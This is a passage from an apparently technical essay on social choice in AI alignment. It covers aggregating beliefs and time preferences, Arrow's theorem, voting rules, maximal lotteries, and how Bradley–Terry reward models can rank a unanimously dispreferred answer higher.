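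This counts against the condition in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that society must adopt any probability everyone shares. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that the condition can commit a planner to a preference that everyone would give up if they pooled what they knew. They add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information.

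Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes a similar objection to the policy that settles bets. If the system is better informed than its principals, following their beliefs gives them worse results. Suppose the robot has good evidence that half of all cakes are red. If Alice and Bob accepted this, each would expect only 0.5 from the bet, and they would ask for the split. The robot should therefore tell them before they choose a policy.

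Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already had this sort of discussion. In their model, each principal knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change their own mind. This rules out the urn example, because Alice would infer Bob's draw from his probability, but it still allows for two people who disagree after hearing each other's arguments and the robot's.

The assumption also matters because principals have a reason to hide their beliefs. Suppose the robot has to ask for probabilities, and Alice reports 0.5 instead of her true 0.9. If Bob is honest, the weights become 5:1 in Alice's favour when the cake is red and 9:5 in Bob's when it is green. Judged by each person's own true beliefs, Alice's expected utility rises from 0.906 to 0.931, while Bob's falls to 0.806.

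### Whether the principals would share the system

Critch and Russell have a practical reason to respect even a spurious agreement: the principals have to be willing to share the system. Suppose Alice and Bob could each build their own system, and each expects theirs to be worth 0.8. Neither would join a shared system that splits the cake, which is worth 0.71 to each of them, but both would join one that settles the bet. Critch and Russell have in mind two countries that might otherwise race to build separate military systems and spend less time on safety.

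This argument doesn't answer Mongin, because it treats unanimity as a condition for cooperation and not as evidence that a policy is good. Two duellists may also agree to share a referee, but that doesn't show that the duel is a good idea. The argument is strong when the alternative to sharing a system is dangerous for everyone, since a system that people refuse to adopt can't protect them, even if its probabilities are sound. It is weak when a government or company can impose the system anyway. A hospital, for example, can allocate beds without letting patients bet their places on a forecast to gain their support.

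Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets about 1% of it and would rather have built his own system. Critch and Russell say that contracts to share a system help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which principals keep some control over the system for later work. A losing principal could do the most damage in that case.

### When one person is more patient

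People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much the future matters. Economists describe patience with a discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.9 counts utility one period from now at 90% of its value, utility two periods from now at 81%, and so on.

Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 and Bob has one of 0.5. They divide one cake now and another after five periods, and utility is again the square root of each share. Alice values the second cake 0.59 times as much as the first, while Bob values it only 0.03 times as much. They can therefore both gain if Bob takes more of the first cake and Alice takes all of the second.

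| Who evaluates | Discount factor | Even split of both cakes | Alice gets 35% of the first and all of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Planner with equal weights | 0.7 | 1.65 | 1.57 |

The planner uses a discount factor between Alice's and Bob's and prefers the even splits, although both of them prefer the other option. As with beliefs, a different compromise wouldn't help, because a planner with fixed weights and one discount factor divides both cakes in the same proportions and so never arranges a trade between Alice and Bob.

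Mongin's complaint has less force here. Alice and Bob like the trade for different reasons, but both can gain from it without either being mistaken. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct degree of patience, which would solve the problem if planners could apply it to everyone. Someone who thinks impatience is an error could then treat Bob's preference as Gilboa and colleagues treat a mistaken belief.

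### Why the weights have to move

Pitis proves that no fixed weights will do. The main idea takes two steps. Let V_A and V_B be the values, judged tomorrow, of what Alice and Bob will get from then on. Today a weighted sum counts that future as

w_A · 0.9 · V_A + w_B · 0.5 · V_B

Tomorrow, a planner with the same weights will maximise w_A · V_A + w_B · V_B. Today's plan and tomorrow's choice will always agree only if the first expression is a constant multiple of this one, but the constant would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5, which is impossible.

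The theorem covers any planner that maximises expected utility, respects shared indifference, keeps to earlier plans and ignores nobody. Such a planner cannot handle every combination of discount factors if its ranking of future options does not depend on the past. In reinforcement learning, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis concludes that a system acting for people with different patience needs non-Markovian rewards, which also depend on history.

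The solution is to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor in every period. In the example, the starting weights are 0.73 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so the planner gives Alice 35% of the first cake. After five periods the weights are 0.43 and 0.03, a ratio of about 14:1, and Alice gets more than 99% of the second cake. The system only has to store one extra number for each person, not everything that has happened.

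The rule for beliefs has the same form. If people differ in both beliefs and patience, a person's weight after t periods is their starting weight, times their discount factor to the power t, times the probability they gave to what the system has observed. Alice has a large weight in futures that mattered a lot to her when the plan was made, either because she thought them likely or because she didn't mind waiting for them.

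Pitis also shows what happens if the weights stay the same. An agent has two objectives, work and play. A period of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a period of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

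The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table. It keeps abandoning the plan it had ranked highest because it follows its own ranking afresh each period. This isn't a unanimity reversal, because constant play is the best result for the play objective. With moving weights, play counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9 in the second period. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

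### The cost of keeping to the plan

Weights that shift over time can leave the impatient person with almost nothing in the long run. With discount factors of 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by 80% every period. If their weights start equal, hers is about 19 times his after five periods and more than 100,000 times his after twenty. Bob agreed to this at the start and has not changed his mind, but he has already consumed his share and has no further reason to honour the agreement.

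If the system returns to equal weights for the second cake, Bob ends up with 0.83 and Alice with 1.01, as judged from the start. Alice would have had 1.12 from two even splits, so if she foresees this, she will refuse the trade and both will lose the gain from it.

But a system that never gives in lets the people who set it up decide everything that follows. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and thinks it is hard to defend over long periods, since preferences change and people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. Treating every generation as a separate stakeholder doesn't solve the problem, because strong Pareto requires a positive weight for each generation. If there are infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink towards zero to keep the total finite. With bounded utilities, some finite number of early generations then decides the outcome.

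The alternative of ignoring time and choosing the policy that does best on average across all periods can violate the Pareto principle. In the example of work and play, this policy is to work forever, but playing once at the start would raise the first period's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later period.

Pitis proposes two compromises. The first resets the weights every N periods, so each block of time has its own plan. The early planners lose little because they care little about the distant future. Someone who plays once and then works for 30 periods is already better off than with constant work, whatever happens afterwards. The drawback is that the agent plays again at every reset.

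The second compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values in every period. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the past to keep. Pitis tests it on an agent that at first prefers to play constantly but gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten periods. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-period preferences. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 periods and then plays once every ten periods. This is worth only 0.002 less, at 3.198, and the later preferences eventually take effect. With η = 0, there is no commitment, and the value drops to 2.635.

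For Alice and Bob, historical discounting also preserves most of the trade. If η = 0.9 and each person's discount factor is measured relative to Alice's, her weight stays constant, while Bob's falls to 22.5% of its starting value after five periods and never goes below 20%. If Alice again gets 35% of the first cake, she now gets 91% of the second and Bob gets 9%. Valued at the start, this division is worth 1.156 to Alice and 0.815 to Bob, and both prefer it to even splits.

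It is not quite Pareto-optimal for the two of them, though. They would both do slightly better if Alice took 33% of the first cake and all of the second, which is worth 1.165 to her and 0.819 to him. Whether this is a fault depends on who the stakeholders are. If they are Alice and Bob as they were when they made the agreement, the system passed over an option they both prefer. If Bob five periods later also counts, the option no longer dominates, because it is worse for him.

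Bob's protection also depends on the planner's own discount factor, which Pitis leaves open. If that factor is 0.7 instead of 0.9, Alice's weight grows without limit under the same formula, while Bob's settles at about 28% of its starting value. The partial reset then only slows his loss of influence. Pitis calls this choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

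## Combining rankings instead of utilities

Some researchers propose aligning AI systems by voting when people's utilities are unknown or cannot be compared. For example, people might rank several possible answers to a question, and a voting method would combine their rankings into one. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that no such method can meet five modest conditions at once.

### Arrow's theorem

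The theorem applies to any finite group of two or more people ranking at least three options. The table gives the conditions, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). Each rule in the last column breaks one condition and meets the other four.

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any rankings people might have | Majority vote on each pair, used only where the results form a ranking |
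| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle | Majority vote on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, x ranks above y | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How society ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | The Borda count, explained below |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no one whose strict preferences society always follows | Ann's own ranking |

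Four of these five rules respect unanimous preferences, so voting doesn't have to override them. The theorem shows only that a method which respects them must violate one of the theorem's other conditions.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Whichever option society picks, there is another that two of the three people prefer.

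Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shows in four steps that any method meeting the first four conditions has a dictator:

1. If everyone puts option b either first or last, society must put b first or last too. Suppose instead that society ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Now let everyone move c above a. Because b is at one end of each person's ranking, they can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c, so independence keeps society's ranking of those pairs the same. Society therefore still ranks a at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, which contradicts weak Pareto.
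2. Start with everyone putting b last, so that society does too, and let people move b to first place one at a time. When b leaves the bottom of society's ranking, it must go straight to the top, by step 1. Call the person whose move causes this Dana.
3. Now let Dana rank a above b and b above c. Everyone else keeps b where it was when Dana moved it, and ranks a and c however they like. The votes on a against b are the same as just before Dana's move, so society ranks a above b. The votes on b against c are the same as just after it, so society ranks b above c. Society therefore ranks a above c, as Dana does, whatever the others think.
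4. Dana thus decides every pair that doesn't include b. The same argument with c in place of b produces someone who decides between a and b. That person must be Dana, because her move in step 2 changed how society ranked those two.

### A vote that selects a dominated option

A series of majority votes can violate weak Pareto, although Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) write in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that every standard voting method satisfies it. Suppose three people rank four options as follows.

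| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | b | d | a | c |
| Ben | a | c | b | d |
| Cara | c | b | d | a |

Ann, Ben and Cara first vote between b and c, and c wins with votes from Ben and Cara. They then vote between c and a, and a wins with votes from Ann and Ben. Finally they vote between a and d, and d wins with votes from Ann and Cara. The procedure selects d, although all three prefer b to d. Nobody notices this unanimity reversal during the voting because b loses in the first round and is never compared with d.

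The cause is a majority cycle with one unanimous link. Everyone prefers b to d, while majorities prefer d to a, a to c, and c to b. Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the four options win, including d. With only three options, a dominated option could not win. If everyone prefers b to d, then anyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to d, so d can't defeat an option that has defeated b.

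A developer could run this procedure without thinking of it as an election, by comparing the best answer so far with each new candidate and keeping whichever the majority prefers. One solution is to remove every dominated option before voting starts. Without d, the same order of votes selects a, which Ben likes best.

### Why weighting the votes doesn't help

Giving some people more votes than others does not generally remove cycles. In an example from *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), 30% of voters rank three options A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The cycle is the same as with three equal voters, because any two of the groups can still outvote the third.

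Weights worked for sums of utilities because a person's gains and losses around a cycle cancel out. Ann's gains from having A instead of B, B instead of C, and C instead of A add up to zero whatever her utilities are. A vote records only the direction of a preference. If Ann ranks A above B and B above C, her votes on the same three pairs count +1, +1 and −1. These add up to 1, and weighting them only multiplies that total.

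If everyone has less than half the votes, one can always divide the voters into three groups and give them these rankings so that majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. If somebody has more than half the votes, there are no cycles, but that person is a dictator.

### The Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a person ranks below it, and adds up the points from everyone. If everyone prefers x to y, x gets more points than y from each person, so x ranks higher. In the example with four options, b scores 6, c scores 5, a scores 4 and d scores 3, so the dominated option comes last.

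Any positional scoring rule has this property if each place in the ranking earns fewer points than the place above it. Plurality voting gives a point only for first place, so two options that nobody ranks first tie at zero, even if everyone prefers one to the other. Its winner is still never dominated, because at least one person ranks it first.

The Borda count violates independence instead. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people who rank three colours. The first row of the table shows the paper's example, and in the second row the first two people have moved green to last place.

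| Two people | Three people | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | Blue, red, green | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Red, blue, green | Blue, red, green | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The winner changes from red to blue even though nobody has changed how they rank red against blue. One could defend this by saying that people who put green between red and blue probably care more about the difference between those two. Places in the ranking would then serve as a rough unit of utility.

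That defence fails when some options are near-copies of others. In the first row, green comes directly below red in everyone's ranking, so it could be a slightly worse version of the same answer. If red and blue were the only options, blue would win by 3 to 2, but adding green makes red win. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that a chatbot's possible responses may often include such clones.

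### What follows for aligning AI

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to the people whose feedback trains a chatbot, and concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI system democratically and that no system can be aligned with everyone. Mishra therefore recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

The advice to publish the rule is sound, because reasonable rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people. Four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

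| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C scores 25, B scores 24 and A scores 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A over B | B |

No preference between two options is unanimous here, so the Pareto principle permits all three results.

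Mishra makes the much stronger claim that universal alignment is impossible, and infers from Sen's liberal paradox that any system trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences bring rights into conflict with unanimity, and Mishra's own example contains no such conflict. From best to worst, one person ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The rights that Mishra describes put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and the only unanimous preference is for 3 over 1, so the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies everything. A chatbot can also give different answers to different users, in which case many private preferences don't conflict with anything.

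Building systems for narrower groups doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, since the theorem applies even to groups of two people. Narrowing the groups helps only if people in the same group have more similar rankings.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more modest lesson from the theorem, recommending relaxing independence and choosing among the many methods this allows. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and a reward model is then trained on the result. A rule such as the Borda count would respect unanimity when combining the rankings, but the reward model might not preserve it, as Ge and colleagues prove for some linear models.

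### With comparable utilities

Arrow used only rankings because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If such comparisons are possible, the theorem no longer applies. Take the cycle among A, B and C again, and suppose everyone's utilities are in the same units.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
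| Cara | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 14 | 14 |

The sum ranks A first, although Ben and Cara prefer C to A, because together they would gain only 5 from C while Ann would lose 10. It always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks any two options independently of a third. Mishra's argument from Arrow therefore fails, and developers don't need to relax independence.

Utilities are hard to obtain. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a version of their proposal in which a model predicts each stakeholder's rating of a response and a formula combines the predictions, but they warn that people can exaggerate. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. The first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the system uses the median instead, the result stays at 6 and this evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. The median also satisfies weak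 Pareto, since it is higher for x than for y if everyone rates x higher. However, it ignores most of the information about strength of preference that made ratings attractive.

### With restricted preferences

Majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions if people's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the options in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Preferences about how cautious a chatbot should be might be single-peaked, with the options running from permissive to moderate to strict. Someone who wants it permissive would then prefer moderate to strict.

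Morreau (2025) remarks in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of A, B and C on a line makes the cycle single-peaked. Each option is somebody's last choice, but if preferences were single-peaked, nobody would rank the middle option last.

Mishra's conclusion is therefore too strong for questions of this kind, but it is harder to say how common such questions are. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can agree with every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that, with at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible responses grows.

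The second result assumes that people's rankings are random and that every ranking has some chance of occurring. Single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings, and with an odd number of voters they produce no cycles, however many responses there are. The result is a good reason to expect cycles on open-ended questions with many possible answers, but it doesn't show how common they are in real feedback. A cycle forces a reward model to go against some majority, but that majority need not be unanimous, so a cycle doesn't imply a unanimity reversal.

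A developer can also hide cycles by accident. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward model must give the same score to any two responses it cannot distinguish. A model that detects more features of the responses can fit people's preferences more closely, but it also has to handle more cycles. In their experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Reducing detail to avoid cycles is risky, though, because a model that cannot distinguish b from d will score them equally even if everyone prefers b.

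### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, agrees that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because such systems may be able to compare different people's preferences. But the paper uses theorems about populations of different sizes to argue that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function.

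One of these, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Only one of the six violates weak Pareto, namely that a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. Maximising total well-being avoids that conclusion but leads to another, the Repugnant Conclusion: for any very happy population, there is a better, much larger one whose lives are barely worth living. As with Arrow's theorem, a designer can keep the Pareto principle by giving up something else. If a decision doesn't affect who exists, summing comparable utilities ranks all the options without these conflicts between populations of different sizes, so Eckersley's argument doesn't rule it out.

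Eckersley proposes that a system should be uncertain about its objective, and considers two ways to make it so. The first is to leave some pairs of options unranked. If several requirements form a cycle, the system has to leave at least two of the pairs in it unranked, because if it left only one, the rankings of the others would settle that one by transitivity.

One example of this approach is to rank one option above another only when everyone prefers it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes falling back on the Pareto front, the set of undominated options, as a common way around Arrow's theorem. In the four-option example, this eliminates d, but the system still has to choose between a, b and c, which form a majority cycle of their own. Eckersley suggests that a system in this position could ask for human supervision, choose at random or look for a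 clearly better option, but concedes that none of these is ideal.

The second way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Eckersley proves that if n requirements form a cycle, at least one of them must fail with probability 1/n or more. Every ranking breaks at least one requirement in the cycle, so the requirements' probabilities of failure add up to at least 1.

Spreading this uncertainty evenly over the cycle among b, d, a and c would make each of its four preferences fail with a probability of 25%, including the preference for b over d that everybody shares. Picking one of the three people at random and using their ranking is better because b then always ranks above d, although each of the three majority preferences fails with a probability of one third.

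### With lotteries over answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a different way to use chance. Suppose two lotteries each produce an answer, and a randomly chosen person says which answer they prefer. A *maximal lottery* is one that no other lottery would beat more than half the time in this contest. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. In the cycle among A, B and C, it gives each answer with probability one third.

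In one experiment, a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, was trained to name a favourite colour from 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the first set of colour rankings, standard training produced a model that almost always answered red, but answered blue when green was not an option. A model trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries answered blue whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model with standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

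A maximal lottery never selects a dominated option. If everyone prefers b to d, then b does at least as well as d against any other option, so moving d's probability to b would produce a lottery that beats the original. In the four-option example, the maximal lottery assigns a probability of one third to each of a, b and c, and zero to d.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only voting rule of this kind that satisfies Arrow's main conditions when outcomes can be random. But this holds only if we judge a lottery by how often people prefer its results, regardless of how much. If we judge it by expected utility, the rule can violate ex ante Pareto, as in the following example.

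| Person | First (10) | Second (9) | Third (8) | Fourth (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | E | C |
| Ben | B | C | E | A |
| Cara | C | A | E | B |

A, B and C form a majority cycle, and each of them beats E by 2 to 1. The maximal lottery therefore gives A, B and C a third each, which is worth about 6.3 to each person. Everyone would rather have E for certain, because it is worth 8 to each of them. Choosing the favourite of a randomly picked person produces the same lottery, so everyone would prefer E to that method too.

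The case may matter in practice, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, leads to maximal lotteries. Liu and colleagues find that this method gives a mixture of answers whenever no single answer beats all the others. They prove that a single winning answer becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three people, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. They welcome this result because a mixture preserves minority preferences, but whether people would want the mixture depends on how they feel about the compromises it leaves out.

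Rankings can't settle that question. If E were worth 1 to everyone instead of 8, the rankings would be the same, but everyone would prefer the lottery to E. A method that uses only rankings and favours no person or option must give A, B and C equal probabilities here. Whatever probability it gives to E, everyone would prefer something else in at least one of the two cases. The developer could ask people directly whether they would rather have E or an equal chance of A, B and C, although Conitzer and colleagues caution that people might find probability distributions hard to compare.

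## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit one reward model to many raters' choices between pairs of answers, rarely to full rankings, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model combines the raters' preferences into one ranking, even though nobody holds a vote or assigns weights to people. That ranking can place one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

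### What the training adds up

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater chooses answer a over answer b depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

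L = Σ ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

with one term for each comparison. A term is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal. It approaches zero as the winner pulls ahead, and if the winner is far behind, it is about as large as the gap.

Grouping the terms by rater turns the loss into a weighted sum:

L = Σ nᵢ · Lᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of comparisons rater i made and Lᵢ is the average loss on them. Nobody chose these weights on ethical grounds. They depend on who hired the raters and how they shared out the work. Suppose raters in one country all prefer a to b, raters in another all prefer b to a, and the first country supplies three times as many comparisons. The loss is then lowest when a is ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the two countries supplied equal numbers, the answers would tie. The strength of anyone's preference makes no difference, because raters only report which answer they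 prefer.

A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies the Pareto principle for the quantities it adds. Here those quantities are the raters' losses, so a reward model that fits every rater's choices better than another does has a lower total loss. But raters care about answers, and a reward model that fits everyone's choices well overall can still score an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

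### When every answer can have its own reward

If the reward model can give each answer any reward at all, the result is a familiar voting rule. At the lowest loss, the number of comparisons each answer won equals the number the model predicts:

wins of a = Σ n(a, b) · P(a over b)

where n(a, b) is how often raters compared a with b, and the sum runs over the other answers. Suppose they compared every pair equally often. Predicted wins then rise with an answer's reward, so the answers with more wins have higher rewards. Counting wins gives the Borda count, and Ge and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that the two rankings are the same. The reward model therefore respects unanimity, as the Borda count does.

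Real data cover only some of the possible pairs, and the guarantee can then fail. Suppose five raters rank four answers as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | x | y | w | z |
| One | z | x | y | w |
| Two | w | z | x | y |

All five prefer x to y. But suppose the developer asks them only to compare x with z, z with w, and w with y. Then x loses to z by 3 to 2, z loses to w by 4 to 1, and w loses to y by 3 to 2. The rewards that fit these results put x below z by 0.41, z below w by 1.39, and w below y by 0.41. So x ends up 2.2 below y, a unanimity reversal caused entirely by the choice of questions. If the developer also asks all five to compare x with y, x ends up about 1.1 above y.

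### When rewards depend on features

A useful reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it cannot store a separate reward for each one. It computes the reward from features, which are numbers that a language model produces to represent the answer. In the linear model that Ge and colleagues study, every answer has a fixed list of features x, and its reward is

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

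Training chooses only the reward vector θ, as when a reward model's developers freeze the underlying language model and train just the last layer. Ge and colleagues also assume that each voter's ranking comes from some vector of the same kind, so the model could reproduce any single voter's ranking perfectly.

They prove that training can reverse a unanimous preference even if every voter supplies a complete ranking. The theorem covers any loss that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the preferred answer falls further behind. The Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines both qualify. The same losses also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires training to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and a reward vector can produce it.

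The proof starts with three answers, a, b and c, that two groups of voters rank in opposite orders. It then adds a copy of each answer, shifted slightly so that everyone prefers the copy c′ to c. The table gives a numerical example in which two voters share the vector (1, 3) and a third has (−1, 0).

| Answer | Features | Utility for each of the two voters | Utility for the third voter | Reward after training |
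|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 4.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.471 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 3.99 | −0.99 | 0.467 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Ge and colleagues give (1, 1) as the first group's vector, which does not in fact rank c′ above c. A vector such as (1, 3) does, so the theorem stands.)

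The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when θ is about (0.464, 0.007). With this θ, c scores higher than c′, although all three voters prefer c′. To rank c′ higher, θ₂ would have to be more than twice θ₁. Averaged over the voters, that would raise the loss on the other comparisons by about 0.05 and lower the loss on the comparison between c′ and c by only about 0.002. The two answers have nearly the same features, so their rewards stay close for any moderate θ, and ranking them correctly hardly changes the total loss.

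### A limit on the length of the reward vector

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example that shows more clearly what goes wrong. It has a single voter and three answers, but θ must have a fixed length of one. The voter's vector is (0.5, 1), and the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's utilities are 0.5 for a, 0.005 for c and 0 for b, so the ranking is a, c, b. The table shows the loss on each comparison for three possible reward vectors.

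| Reward vector | a over b | a over c | c over b | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.322 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| (0.45, 0.89), the voter's own direction | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.691 | 1.681 |

The unit vector with the lowest loss is about (1.00, 0.004), which is almost the same as the first row of the table. It ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. The voter's own direction gets all three comparisons right but has the highest loss in the table. Turning θ towards the first axis widens the gaps between a and the other two answers, which lowers the loss more than ranking b and c correctly does.

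Without the limit, training could keep lengthening θ in the voter's direction. With θ = (500, 1000), for example, c beats b by 5 and a beats both by more than 490, so the total loss is only about 0.007. Raising the limit on θ's length above about 7.5 is enough to make the best vector rank c above b.

The example with three voters has no explicit limit, but their disagreement has a similar effect. If two-thirds of voters prefer a to b, the loss on that pair is lowest when the gap is ln 2, or 0.69. At a gap of 10, the average loss is 3.3 instead of 0.64, because each voter who prefers b contributes about 10. So training can't simply lengthen θ until a small unanimous gap becomes large, since the disputed gaps would grow too. If the disputed comparisons span the whole feature space, θ can't grow freely in any direction. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the result as a finite budget, and comparisons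 between answers with very different features have the most influence on how training allocates it. This is another way training gives some preferences more weight than others without anyone deciding it should.

Disagreement does no harm if there are few answers and many features. With two features and three answers that do not lie on a line, a linear model can produce any differences between their rewards, so it behaves like the unrestricted model above. Hollender and Kraiczy find that adding a fourth answer, nearly identical to one of the three, is enough to produce a reversal.

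### Larger models

More flexible reward models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference, even with only three voters whose utilities are linear. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the parameters have a suitable finite limit.

Both proofs again use two nearly identical answers, and the voters disagree about every pair except these two. There are enough other answers to fix the shape of the reward function near the two. That shape puts them in the wrong order, and the comparison between them has too little influence to correct it. Fixing the shape of a more flexible model takes more answers, so the construction uses 4 answers for a polynomial of degree one and 112 for degree ten. For networks, it uses 27 answers at width two and 1,683 at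 width ten.

The theorems show that no fixed network size is safe for every possible dataset, but they do not show that a large network is likely to fail on the data it receives. For any particular set of answers, a large enough network can give each answer its own reward, and the Borda result then applies if raters compared every pair equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

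### How much a reversal matters

In the six-answer example, c scores only about 0.005 more than c′, and both score far below a, so a chatbot trained to maximise the reward would choose neither. But a small change to the example gives a dominated answer the highest reward. Suppose a′ is the copy with the extra 0.005 in its second feature, while b′ and c′ differ from b and c only in the first. Everyone now prefers a′ to a, but the trained vector is almost the same as before, so a scores 0.936 and a′ scores 0.931.

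The harm from choosing a over a′ depends on how well the features reflect what people care about. The proofs require the two answers to have similar features, but answers with similar features may have very different effects. Two pieces of medical advice could be identical except for the position of a decimal point in the dose. If their features are nearly the same, comparing them has little influence on training, even if every rater would choose the correct dose without hesitation. In the linear model each voter's utility depends on the same features, but the theorems use only the voters' rankings. Multiplying a voter's vector by a million would make that voter's loss of utility from a reversal a million times larger without changing the training data.

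### Changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions under which the linear model respects unanimity. Each comparison has a difference vector, the winner's features minus the loser's. Suppose these vectors all have the same length and cover every direction evenly, and at least two voters have different directions. Then, for a broad class of convex losses that includes Bradley–Terry, the best θ satisfies the Pareto principle over the entire feature space, including pairs that no voter compared.

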